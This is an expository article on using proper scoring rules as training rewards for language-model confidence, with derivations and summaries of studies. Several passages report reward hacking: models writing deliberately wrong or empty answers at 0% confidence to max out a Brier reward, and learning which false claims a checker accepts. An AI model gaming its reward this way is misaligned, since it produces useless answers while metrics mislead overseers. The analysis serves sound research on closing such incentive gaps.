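# Proper scoring rules as training rewards for language models and the incentives they leave open

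## Proper scores and what they reward

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters get the highest average grade by stating the probability they actually believe. Meteorologists developed these rules in the mid-twentieth century to grade rain forecasts. Since 2024, researchers have also used them as rewards when training large language models, so that the models state honestly how confident they are in their answers.

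Suppose a model is asked in which year the Suez Canal opened. It reasons for a few lines, answers "1869" and adds a confidence of 70%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to respond in this format. A checker (here a stored reference answer) labels the answer a = 1 if it is correct and a = 0 if it is wrong. The training program then computes the reward from a and the stated confidence, q = 0.7. If the reward is −(q − a)², a correct answer earns −(0.7 − 1)² = −0.09 and a wrong answer earns −(0.7 − 0)² = −0.49. The model earns the best possible reward, 0, by writing "100%" next to a correct answer, but also by writing "0%" next to a wrong one.

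Once the model has written "1869", the answer is either right or wrong, but a predictor with limited information or computing time can still be uncertain about a settled fact, as Damani and colleagues note in a footnote. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, given what the model can compute. It can also be read as a frequency, the share of correct answers among all the questions that the model cannot distinguish from this one.

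### Definition and proof

A forecaster who states q for a claim with probability p expects a reward of

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0),

where S(q, 1) is the reward if the claim turns out true and S(q, 0) the reward if it turns out false. The standard definitions come from the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A rule is proper if, for every p, no report earns more in expectation than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report earns less. Under a rule that is proper but not strictly so, honesty is one of the best reports and there may be others just as good.

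Three strictly proper scores come up again and again:

| Score | Reward if true | Reward if false | Rewards at q = 0.7 (true / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | −(1 − q)² | −q² | −0.09 / −0.49 |
| Logarithmic | ln q | ln(1 − q) | −0.36 / −1.20 |
| Spherical | q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) | 0.92 / 0.39 |

Papers use different conventions for the Brier score, but these don't change which report is best. The score is the squared difference, a penalty, so it takes a minus sign when used as a reward. Gneiting and Raftery add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the figure.

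For the Brier score the proof of properness takes three lines. The expected reward is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²
= −q² + 2pq − p
= −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term of the last line contains q. It is zero when q = p and negative everywhere else, so the honest report is the single best one. With a belief of 0.7 the numbers come out as follows:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
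|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.7 × (−0.25) + 0.3 × (−0.25) = −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | 0.7 × (−0.01) + 0.3 × (−0.81) = −0.25 |

Misstating a probability in either direction lowers the expected reward by the square of the misstatement. A misstatement of 0.2 lowers it by 0.04, and one of 0.05 by only 0.0025. By comparison, the reward on a single question at q = 0.7 differs by 0.40 depending on whether the answer is correct. The incentive for honesty is therefore real but weak near the honest probability, and a training run needs many questions to distinguish 70% from 75%.

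A reward can easily fail to be proper. Suppose the reward is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is q for a correct answer and 1 − q for a wrong one. A forecaster who believes an answer is 70% likely to be correct earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by reporting 70%, but 0.70 by reporting 100%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, point to a published reward for language models that penalises the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. This reward is also not proper, so a model does not necessarily gain by being calibrated.

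### Where the scores came from

The oldest of the three scores comes from the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing verification schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to analyse the weather. He wanted a scheme that could not influence forecasters in any undesirable way. He illustrated his score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), with ten actual forecasts of rain or no rain that scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42. Saying 20% every time would have scored 0.44.

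Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. McCarthy gave a general description of all proper scores for a finite set of outcomes in 1956, and Savage made the scores a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971, according to the history in *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Winkler and Murphy apparently introduced the word "proper" in 1968. Gneiting and Raftery extended the description of proper scores to general outcome spaces in a 2007 paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

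Brier's forecasters did not choose what to forecast. They were asked only whether it would rain. A language model that answers a question and then grades its own answer produces both the claim and the probability assigned to it.

### The convex function behind every proper score

Savage's result, in the rigorous form that Gneiting and Raftery gave it, covers the proper scores for a yes/no claim all at once, apart from some badly behaved cases with infinite values. Take any convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1, meaning a curve on which a straight line between two points never runs below the curve. Then

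S(q, a) = G(q) + G′(q)(a − q)

is a proper score, where G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. If the curve is strictly convex, with no straight stretches, the score is strictly proper. Conversely, every proper score has this form for some convex G.

Replacing the label a by its average, p, gives the expected reward, G(q) + G′(q)(p − q), which is the height at p of the tangent to the curve at q. A convex curve never runs below its tangents, so this height cannot exceed G(p), and the forecaster reaches G(p) by reporting q = p. The converse also holds. For any fixed report, the expected reward is a straight line in p. Under a proper score, honest reporting gives the highest of these lines at each p, so its expected reward is a convex function of p, because the upper edge of a family of straight lines is always convex.

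So G(p), which is used to build scores, is also the reward that an honest forecaster expects. For the Brier score it is −p(1 − p), the term left over in the proof above. For the logarithmic score it is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of Shannon's entropy, and for the spherical score it is √(p² + (1 − p)²).

| Chance of being right | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.71 |
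| 0.3 or 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three are worst at one half. A forecaster with an even chance of being right expects −0.25 under the Brier score, and no adjustment of the stated confidence will improve on that. A different claim will. Swapping the coin-flip claim for a near-certain one raises the expected reward by almost 0.25, and it makes no difference whether the new claim is near-certainly true or near-certainly false. Most of the incentive gaps in training follow from this fact. (An incentive gap is a choice that affects the reward and that properness does not govern, such as which claim to make.)

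Every strictly proper score has this problem. Its G must be strictly convex and therefore cannot be flat, so the reward an honest forecaster expects varies with the claim's probability, p. A designer can tilt the curve. For example, an extra reward of 1 for a correct answer adds p to G, so true claims receive a higher reward than false ones, but G is still strictly convex.

The same fact affects evaluation. A model that truthfully reports 95% confidence in every answer will average about −0.05, while one that truthfully reports 60% will average −0.24. Gneiting and Raftery therefore warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

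### Calibration and discrimination

Good confidences have two separate virtues, calibration and discrimination. Confidences are calibrated when they match the share of claims that prove correct. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites a definition by the statistician Dawid in terms of weather: for every number t, it rains on about a fraction t of the days when the forecast is t. Discrimination is how well the confidences separate correct claims from incorrect ones.

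The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Damani and colleagues compute it by sorting answers into ten bins by stated confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps with weights for the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

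Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 480 are correct, and 400 answers at 55% confidence, of which 220 are correct. The first bin has a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy and the second has none, so the ECE (lower is better) is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the confidences carry no information about which answers are correct.

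Neither measure is enough on its own. A model that is right on 63% of questions and gives 63% as its confidence every time has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a paper on reward models, therefore reports ECE but never uses it to decide a comparison.

Damani and colleagues found the opposite failure in their experiments on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine several passages. When they measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, the AUROC was 0.72, the highest in the comparison, but the ECE was a poor 0.36. The confidence values ranked the answers informatively but were far too high. The average Brier score responds to both ranking and calibration, and statisticians split it into three parts to see which one is lacking.

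### The correctness reward and GRPO

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own outputs. The model samples a response to a prompt, a program assigns the response a numerical reward, and an update makes high-reward responses more probable. For mathematics and factual questions, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

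The expected value of this reward is p regardless of the stated confidence, so an answer gets the same reward whether the model writes "55%" or "99%" beside it. The corresponding convex function, G(p) = p, is a straight line, so the reward is proper but not strictly proper. Tan and colleagues classify it as only weakly proper.

However, grading that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else rewards guessing. An answer with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai and colleagues show that under this rule a guess always does at least as well as an abstention, and they find that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade this way. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes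 far fewer errors because it often abstains.

The reward also affects the probabilities with which the model picks its answers. *SanSi* (2026) points out that when a model chooses among fixed options, the expected reward is largest when all the probability sits on one option. A model that gives its top option a 70% chance of being right still gets the highest expected reward by choosing it every time. Its choice probability for that option is then too high to be read as a confidence.

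Experimental results are consistent with this. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through training with a correctness-only reward. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the paper's measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362, though this is one model on a small test. In the HotpotQA experiment, the model that Damani and colleagues trained for correctness alone reached 63.0% accuracy, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that wrote "100%" after every answer would get the same scores. The researchers asked this model for a confidence only at evaluation, so the training reward had never depended on it.

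Most of the experiments with confidence rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model samples a group of responses, and each response i receives a reward Rᵢ. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) writes out the next step, which converts rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

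where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less so, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the model.

Suppose four responses give the same wrong answer with confidences of 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%. Their Brier rewards are −0.81, −0.49, −0.25 and −0.04. The mean is about −0.40, so the update favours the two lower confidences, the 20% most of all. If the answer were correct, the order would reverse. Over many similar questions with a 70% success rate, the raw rewards are highest on average for a confidence of 70%. With the 1-or-0 reward, all four responses earn 0 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about confidence from the group.

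### What properness assumes

Suppose a forecaster reports probability q for a claim whose label equals 1 with probability p. Under a strictly proper score, q = p is the only best report if the label records whether the claim is true, p does not depend on q, the forecaster chooses q to maximise its expected score, and q affects its reward only through that score. Each of these conditions can fail in training, and each failure leaves a different gap in the guarantee.

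Of the conditions that proper scoring rules depend on, language models most readily break the requirement that the claim be fixed, because they write the claims themselves. The expected reward for honest confidence is highest near zero and one, so a model may gain by giving an answer it can tell is wrong and stating a confidence near zero, which Tan and colleagues call confidence reward hacking. It may also make trivial claims, word a claim so loosely that almost any outcome fits, or decline to answer. The stated confidence can be honest in all of these cases.

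The guarantee that a proper score rewards honest reports assumes that the forecaster, or in training the algorithm, maximises the expected score. Economists who pay people for probability judgements have long known that this assumption matters, and *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) notes that the theory needs strong auxiliary assumptions to recover beliefs from reports. A risk-averse forecaster, for example, will report probabilities that differ from its beliefs. Transforming the reward can also distort the incentive, even when the transformation looks harmless. Meteorologists often rescale a score against a reference forecast to obtain a "skill score", and Gneiting and Raftery show that the result is generally improper even when the original score is proper. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also transforms the reward, and *Uncalibrated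 Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that it produced severe overconfidence on outcomes with real randomness.

If the label is unreliable, the score is still proper, but the report with the highest expected reward is the probability that the checker will accept the claim, rather than the probability that the claim is true. If a checker accepts every true claim and 30% of false ones, the best report for a claim with a 0.7 chance of being true is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79. A model can then raise its reward by learning which false claims the checker accepts.

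Finally, the report must have no side effects. The confidence a forecaster states now may change which questions come later or how later reports are graded. In a contest that rewards only the top scorer, an exaggerated forecast can be worth the risk because second place earns no more than last. Some forecasts also change the event they predict. For example, a widely believed prediction that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure. In these cases, the forecaster can gain from the report's influence as well as its accuracy.

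## Choosing between the Brier, logarithmic and other scores

The simplest way to train with a proper score is to let the model answer as before and train only the confidence it writes afterwards. When Tan and colleagues instead trained answers and confidence together with a Brier or logarithmic reward alone, the models ended with accuracies near zero. With the answer fixed, the same confidence report maximizes expected reward under every strictly proper score. The scores differ in how heavily they penalize other reports, and that affects a model that is still learning.

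### What a misstated probability costs

If a model states q when its chance of being right is p, its miscalibration penalty, as Tan and colleagues call it, is the expected reward for stating p minus the expected reward for stating q. When q differs from p by a small amount d, the penalty is roughly ½G″(p)d², where G″ is the second derivative of the score's convex function G.

The Brier score has a curvature of 2 everywhere, so reporting q when the probability is p lowers the expected score by exactly (p − q)², whatever p is. The logarithmic score has a curvature of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.99. Under this score, the same misreport lowers the expected score by p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which has no upper limit. The spherical score's curvature is highest at p = 0.5, where it is about 2.8, and falls to 1 at p = 0 and p = 1.

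| Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost | Spherical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.144 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.367 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.010 | infinite | 0.006 |

Under the Brier score, if an answer has a 90% chance of being correct, calling it certain lowers the model's expected reward by the same amount as calling it 80% likely. This makes the Brier score a poor fit for uses where people act on "99.9%" without checking. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty heavily, but it also penalizes the model heavily for labelling errors. If the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer that the model gave with 99.9% confidence, the reward is −6.9 under the logarithmic score and about −1 under the Brier score.

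### Clipping the logarithmic score

Under the logarithmic score, a wrong answer at 100% confidence would earn ln 0, which is minus infinity, and no training run can average that with other rewards. The usual remedy is to clip the confidence, treating reports below a small number ε as ε and reports above 1 − ε as 1 − ε. With ε = 0.001, the worst possible reward is ln 0.001 ≈ −6.9.

Clipping makes all reports between 0.999 and 1 equivalent. The score is still proper, since an honest 99.95% earns as much as any other report, but it is no longer strictly proper in that range. Clipping also puts a finite price on claiming certainty, and a model that may use only a few numbers will sometimes find this price worth paying. Suppose it must choose a whole number from 0 to 10, and "10" counts as 0.999. Saying "10" beats saying "9" when

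p × ln(0.999/0.9) > (1 − p) × ln(0.1/0.001),

which holds for p above about 0.978. Under the Brier score the changeover comes at the midpoint, 0.95. A "10" therefore reflects a higher chance of being right under the clipped logarithmic score, although it still isn't certainty.

The choice of ε also affects reports between "0" and "10" if the designer rescales the rewards to a fixed range. When ε = 0.001 and the rewards run linearly from −1 to 1, a correct answer with a report of "9" earns 0.97 and a wrong one earns 0.33. Only a wrong answer at "10", or a correct one at "0", earns −1. A smaller ε brings the rewards for wrong answers below "10" even closer together.

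Tan and colleagues avoid the logarithmic score's infinite penalty in another way. Their models state a whole number from 0 to 100, and the reward program adds 0.5 and divides by 101, so "100" counts as 0.995.

### A logarithmic reward: Rewarding Doubt

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used a logarithmic reward, clipped with ε = 0.001, to train a model's stated confidence. The paper's text describes the clipping correctly, but the printed formula for wrong answers puts the limit at the wrong end and would still give ln 0 at full confidence. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and the training questions came from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection.

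The model first wrote an answer. The researchers then held that answer fixed, had the model state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and trained only the confidence, using the reinforcement learning algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Their checker accepted an answer if its word overlap with a reference answer scored above 0.5. A response in the wrong format earned −3, compared with the normal range of −1 to 1.

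| Method on TriviaQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Probe on internal activations | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Stated confidence after logarithmic reward | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

Before training, the model mostly stated confidences of 8 or more. After training, its confidences covered a wider range and distinguished right from wrong answers much better, while its accuracy did not change. The probe in the third row is a small separate classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations. Its low ECE suggests that the model already contained information about whether its answers were correct, and that training mainly taught it to state that information.

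The ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.026 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.321 to 0.092 for Gemma-2-9B. In all of these cases the probe was better calibrated than the trained confidence. For every model, the expected logarithmic score is best when the reported confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct, so the remaining calibration error came from a failure to learn to report that probability.

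Transfer to other subjects was also uneven. On medical exam questions, the ECE of the model trained on trivia improved from 0.448 to 0.115, and its AUROC improved from 0.51 to 0.66. On common-sense questions, its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but its ECE stayed at about 0.29.

In a second experiment, the model listed several answers to each question from QAMPARI, a dataset of questions with many correct answers, and gave a confidence after each answer. Training lowered the ECE from 0.532 to 0.082 and raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.69, though another table in the paper gives 0.106 and 0.73 for the trained model in the same setting. The AUROC is more informative here because only about a quarter of the listed answers were correct, so a model could have removed most of its calibration error by stating low confidence throughout. A model trained only on single answers reached an ECE of 0.178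 and an AUROC of 0.66 on the same task. Its calibration was far better than the untrained model's but well short of the specialised model's.

### Brier rewards and losses: SaySelf and ConfTuner

According to Tan and colleagues, SaySelf (Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts with supervised fine-tuning on empirical correctness rates and then applies reinforcement learning with a Brier-based reward. In the first stage, the model imitates precomputed confidence figures, so errors in those figures carry over. The second stage needs only a correctness label for each answer.

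Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, dropped the computed figures altogether. Their method is supervised throughout, and its only target is whether the answer was correct. After the model has written an answer and the word "Confidence", it assigns a probability to each possible next token. ConfTuner takes the tokens for 0 to N, usually with N = 100, and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the model gives probability wᵢ to the number i, and a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

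Σ wᵢ (a − i/N)².

This is the Brier score that the model would get on average if it drew its confidence from those probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its chance of being right. For a chance of 0.667, that is the token "67". To see why, take the average over right and wrong answers:

Σ wᵢ [(i/N − p)² + p(1 − p)].

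When a model varies the confidence it states, its expected Brier penalty is the average of the expected penalties for each number, weighted by how often it states that number. The penalty is lowest when the model always states the available number nearest to p, its chance of being right. Varying the number can raise the penalty even if the stated confidences average to p. For example, a model with a 65% chance of being right that states "40" and "90" equally often has the correct mean, but each report is off by 0.25, so its expected penalty is 0.0625 higher than if it always stated "65".

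Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on five datasets. They also retrained SaySelf on the same models, using its original training data.

| Average ECE over five datasets | Before training | SaySelf | ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.249 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.341 | 0.287 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.406 | 0.188 |

ConfTuner had the lowest average ECE for every model. But for Qwen2.5-7B, its ECE on HotpotQA itself was 0.42, and a competing method was better calibrated on two of the other datasets. As with the logarithmic reward, proving which report is best gives little indication of how close a given model will get to it.

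These results don't show whether the Brier or the logarithmic score is better for training. The two groups used different training questions, and one reinforced sampled confidences while the other computed a loss over all possible confidences. A fair comparison would use the same questions and training method and change only the score.

### Sampling an answer or scoring all of them

Reinforcement learning can also train a model on the Brier score without the model stating a number. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) describe a model that sorts court communications for a public legal office. It gives a probability to each of a fixed list of options and generates no text. They derive an identity that they credit to the developer of an open reimplementation of Jev, a commercial model of the same kind whose training method is unpublished.

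Let πₖ be the model's probability for option k, and let cₖ be 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise. The training program draws an option according to these probabilities and pays "correct minus stated probability", cₖ − πₖ. A correct option with a stated probability of 0.3 earns 0.7, and a wrong one with 0.5 earns −0.5. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, multiplies this reward by ∇ ln πₖ, the direction of parameter change that most increases the log-probability of the drawn option. On average the update is

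Σ πₖ (cₖ − πₖ) ∇ ln πₖ
= Σ (cₖ − πₖ) ∇πₖ
= −½ ∇ Σ (πₖ − cₖ)².

The second line uses πₖ ∇ ln πₖ = ∇πₖ. The last line is minus half the gradient of the Brier score, so following it lowers the score. An ordinary correctness reward favours putting all the probability on the top option. Subtracting the stated probability from that reward thus trains the model to give honest probabilities.

The identity depends on REINFORCE treating the reward as a constant, even though the reward contains πₖ. "Correct minus stated probability" is not a proper scoring rule for a forecaster who can choose π freely. With two options and a 0.7 chance that the first is correct, the average reward is highest at π = 0.6. A training method that directly maximized the average reward would therefore settle on 0.6 instead of 0.7.

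If the correct option is known, the program can compute the Brier score over all options and follow its gradient directly instead of drawing an option at random. This leads to the same optimum without sampling noise, and Antunes and colleagues train their model this way. They reserve reinforcement learning for cases where only the result of the chosen action is visible. For example, sending a document to one department shows whether that department was right, but not which other one would have been. Reinforcement learning is also necessary for written reasoning, because the program can score the confidence token at the end directly but cannot differentiate through the sampled words that led up to it.

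Direct training also makes it easy to combine scores, because a sum of proper scores is proper. Antunes and colleagues and *SanSi* both add the logarithmic and Brier penalties. Antunes and colleagues include the logarithmic penalty to correct confident mistakes strongly, and the Brier penalty because it is bounded, so that a few wrong labels do not dominate. The logarithmic penalty corrects confident mistakes much more strongly than the Brier penalty does. Suppose a model computes a yes/no probability by passing an internal number, the logit, through the standard S-shaped function, and assigns 99% to a false claim. The gradient of the logarithmic penalty with respect to the logit is then 0.99. For the Brier penalty it is 2 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02. A model that starts out badly overconfident can therefore be slow to recover under the Brier score alone. The sum keeps the strong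 correction, but its logarithmic part still has no upper limit, so it only partly protects against wrong labels.

After training with the loss, Antunes and colleagues also fit a temperature on held-out examples. The temperature is a single factor that makes all probabilities more or less extreme. They limit the range of temperatures allowed, because if the model gets every held-out example right, the best-fitting temperature would otherwise push all probabilities to 0 or 1.

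### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

Two rewards can have the same best report and still differ in which mistakes they penalize more. Tan and colleagues arranged a family of rewards by which mistakes they penalize more. The plain correctness reward, which ignores the stated confidence q, is at one end. The Brier score plus a reward of 1 for a correct answer is in the middle and penalizes overstated and understated confidence equally. The "Brier-log hybrid" is at the other end and gives q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Two adjustable series, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, fall in between, and a larger k makes their asymmetry stronger.

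The lean comes from where the curvature lies. Overstating a probability costs

∫ (x − p) G″(x) dx, taken from p to q,

so only the curvature above p matters for overstatement, and only the curvature below p for understatement. The hybrid has a curvature of 1/(1 − x), which grows towards certainty. In the Overconfidence series the curvature is greatest near zero. For an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right, the costs work out as follows:

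| Reward | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier plus correctness | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

A model that is unsure of its own chance of being right, p, should report its average estimate under any strictly proper score, because the expected reward for a given report is linear in p. If it thinks p is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8, it should say 0.7. Tan and colleagues suggest instead that this uncertainty gives the model an incentive to err on the side with the smaller penalty. The difference in penalties matters when the report misses the value the model is aiming for, because the model has too little capacity to express the right number, training stops early, or the sampled confidence varies between attempts. If a report will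 randomly land 0.2 too high or too low, the model earns more on average under the hybrid by aiming a little low.

Tan and colleagues tested three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, on mathematics and on HotpotQA. They trained the answers and confidences together and measured the bias as accuracy minus average confidence. On BigMath, a mathematics dataset, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident under the correctness reward, slightly less so under Overconfidence-1000, and well calibrated under both the Brier reward and the hybrid. The other datasets and models showed a similar trend, except for Qwen3-4B on the harder DeepMath-103K, where many badly formatted responses distorted the accuracy.

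The order matches the theory, but asymmetry may not be the only cause. Overconfidence-1000 also penalizes every error lightly. Its penalty for stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 is a tenth of the Brier reward's. Models tend to be overconfident before this training starts, so a weak penalty would leave them that way even if it were symmetric. Qwen2.5-3B trained with the hybrid also answered only 33% of the easy DeepMath questions correctly, compared with 51% under the Brier reward. The symmetric score is the safer default for a designer without a strong reason to fear one kind of error more than the other.

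### Numerical hedging and the incentive to find out more

A model hedges numerically when it states a typical or middling number instead of one fitted to the question. Proper scoring rules do not reward this. If a model can tell that an answer is 95% likely to be right but states 60%, its Brier score is worse by 0.35² ≈ 0.12 on average than if it had stated 95%. But the model may have learned only to give hedged numbers, and the reward for learning to fit them to the question can be small.

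The earlier model, which is right on 63% of questions and always says 63%, has an expected Brier reward of −0.233. If it learns to tell apart two equally common groups of questions, one where it is right 90% of the time and one where it is right 36% of the time, its expected reward rises to −0.160. The gain of 0.073 is the variance of p across the questions, and this holds in general for the Brier score.

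Most of the gain comes from the first coarse distinctions. If the chances of being right are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a constant 50% costs 1/12, or 0.083, relative to perfect knowledge of p. A model that uses n evenly spaced numbers reduces this cost to 1/(12n²):

| Numbers in use | Average cost | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.009 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.003 | 96% |
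| 10 | 0.001 | 99% |

Under the Brier score, a model that says only "20%", "50%" and "80%" is close to the best reward it could get, so further training does little to make its probabilities more precise. Reinforcement learning also can't make "73%" more likely unless the model sometimes writes it. Rounded probabilities may be good enough if users only want to know which answers to check, but not if they must distinguish 95% from 99%. The logarithmic score gives a much stronger incentive to make that distinction.

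A model could also test its answer by a second method before stating a confidence, but this makes the response longer. Suppose its confidence is 0.7, and a check would move it to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. The value of the check is the average of G, the expected score of an honest report, after the check minus G before it. This is 0.04 under the Brier score and 0.10 under the logarithmic score. If the designer subtracts more than 0.04 for the extra length, the check lowers the model's expected reward under the Brier score, even though the answer is fixed and the model reports its confidence honestly.

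The scores also favour different checks. Suppose a model gives its answer a 0.95 chance of being correct, and a check would confirm the answer nine times in ten and otherwise lower that chance to 0.5. The check raises the expected reward by 0.02 under the Brier score and by 0.13 under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score gives relatively more reward for testing answers that already look safe, while the Brier score gives relatively more for resolving doubtful ones.

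Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, and separately Li, Hartline and co-authors, have studied which proper scores best reward precision or effort. A score with a sharp bend in G can reward evidence much more than the Brier score does. Suppose the reward is 1 if the stated confidence is on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise, so that G(p) is the larger of p and 1 − p. For a model that starts at 0.5, evidence that moves it to 0.7 or 0.3 raises the expected reward by 0.20, five times as much as under the Brier score, although both rewards span a range of 1. However, "51%" now earns as much as "99%", so the designer has to add some Brier score to keep the model reporting its confidence honestly. The bend must also be in the right place. If a check would move a model from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5, the bent score alone gives no reward for checking, because G is straight between 0.5 and 0.9.

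## Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

If the Brier score alone is the reward, a model that writes its own answers can get the highest possible reward on almost any question, including those it cannot answer, by writing an answer that is certainly wrong and giving it 0% confidence. On the Suez Canal question, "1869" with an honest confidence of 70% earns −0.21 on average, while "banana" with a confidence of 0% earns 0, the maximum.

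Damani and colleagues tested this by taking a model they had already trained for correctness, with 63.0% accuracy on HotpotQA, and training it further on the Brier reward alone, applied to the whole response. The model soon wrote empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0%, but its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00, so anyone monitoring only calibration would have thought the run had succeeded.

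### Correctness minus the Brier score

The obvious repair is to pay the model for being right as well. Damani and colleagues call their version Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). Its reward is

a − (q − a)²,

so a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The average of a is p, and the Brier part averages −(q − p)² − p(1 − p), as in the proof that the Brier score is proper. Together they give

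p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer with the largest p and stating q = p. Its expected reward is then p². If it gives "1869" a 0.7 chance and "1859" a 0.2 chance, reporting those confidences honestly earns 0.49 and 0.04 on average. Answering "banana" with 0% confidence still earns 0, but that is now the lowest reward of the three.

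Damani and colleagues prove a two-part theorem. For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals that answer's chance of being right. Among answers whose confidence is set this way, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be right.

### How much a correct answer has to pay

The theorem extends to other proper scores if the reward for correctness is large enough. Let the reward be λa + S(q, a), where λ is the extra payment for a correct answer. An honest model expects λp + G(p), where G is the score's convex function. This has to rise with p, or a less likely answer could earn more than a likelier one. Its slope is λ + G′(p), and G′(p) equals S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), so the condition is

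S(p, 0) − S(p, 1) ≤ λ for every p.

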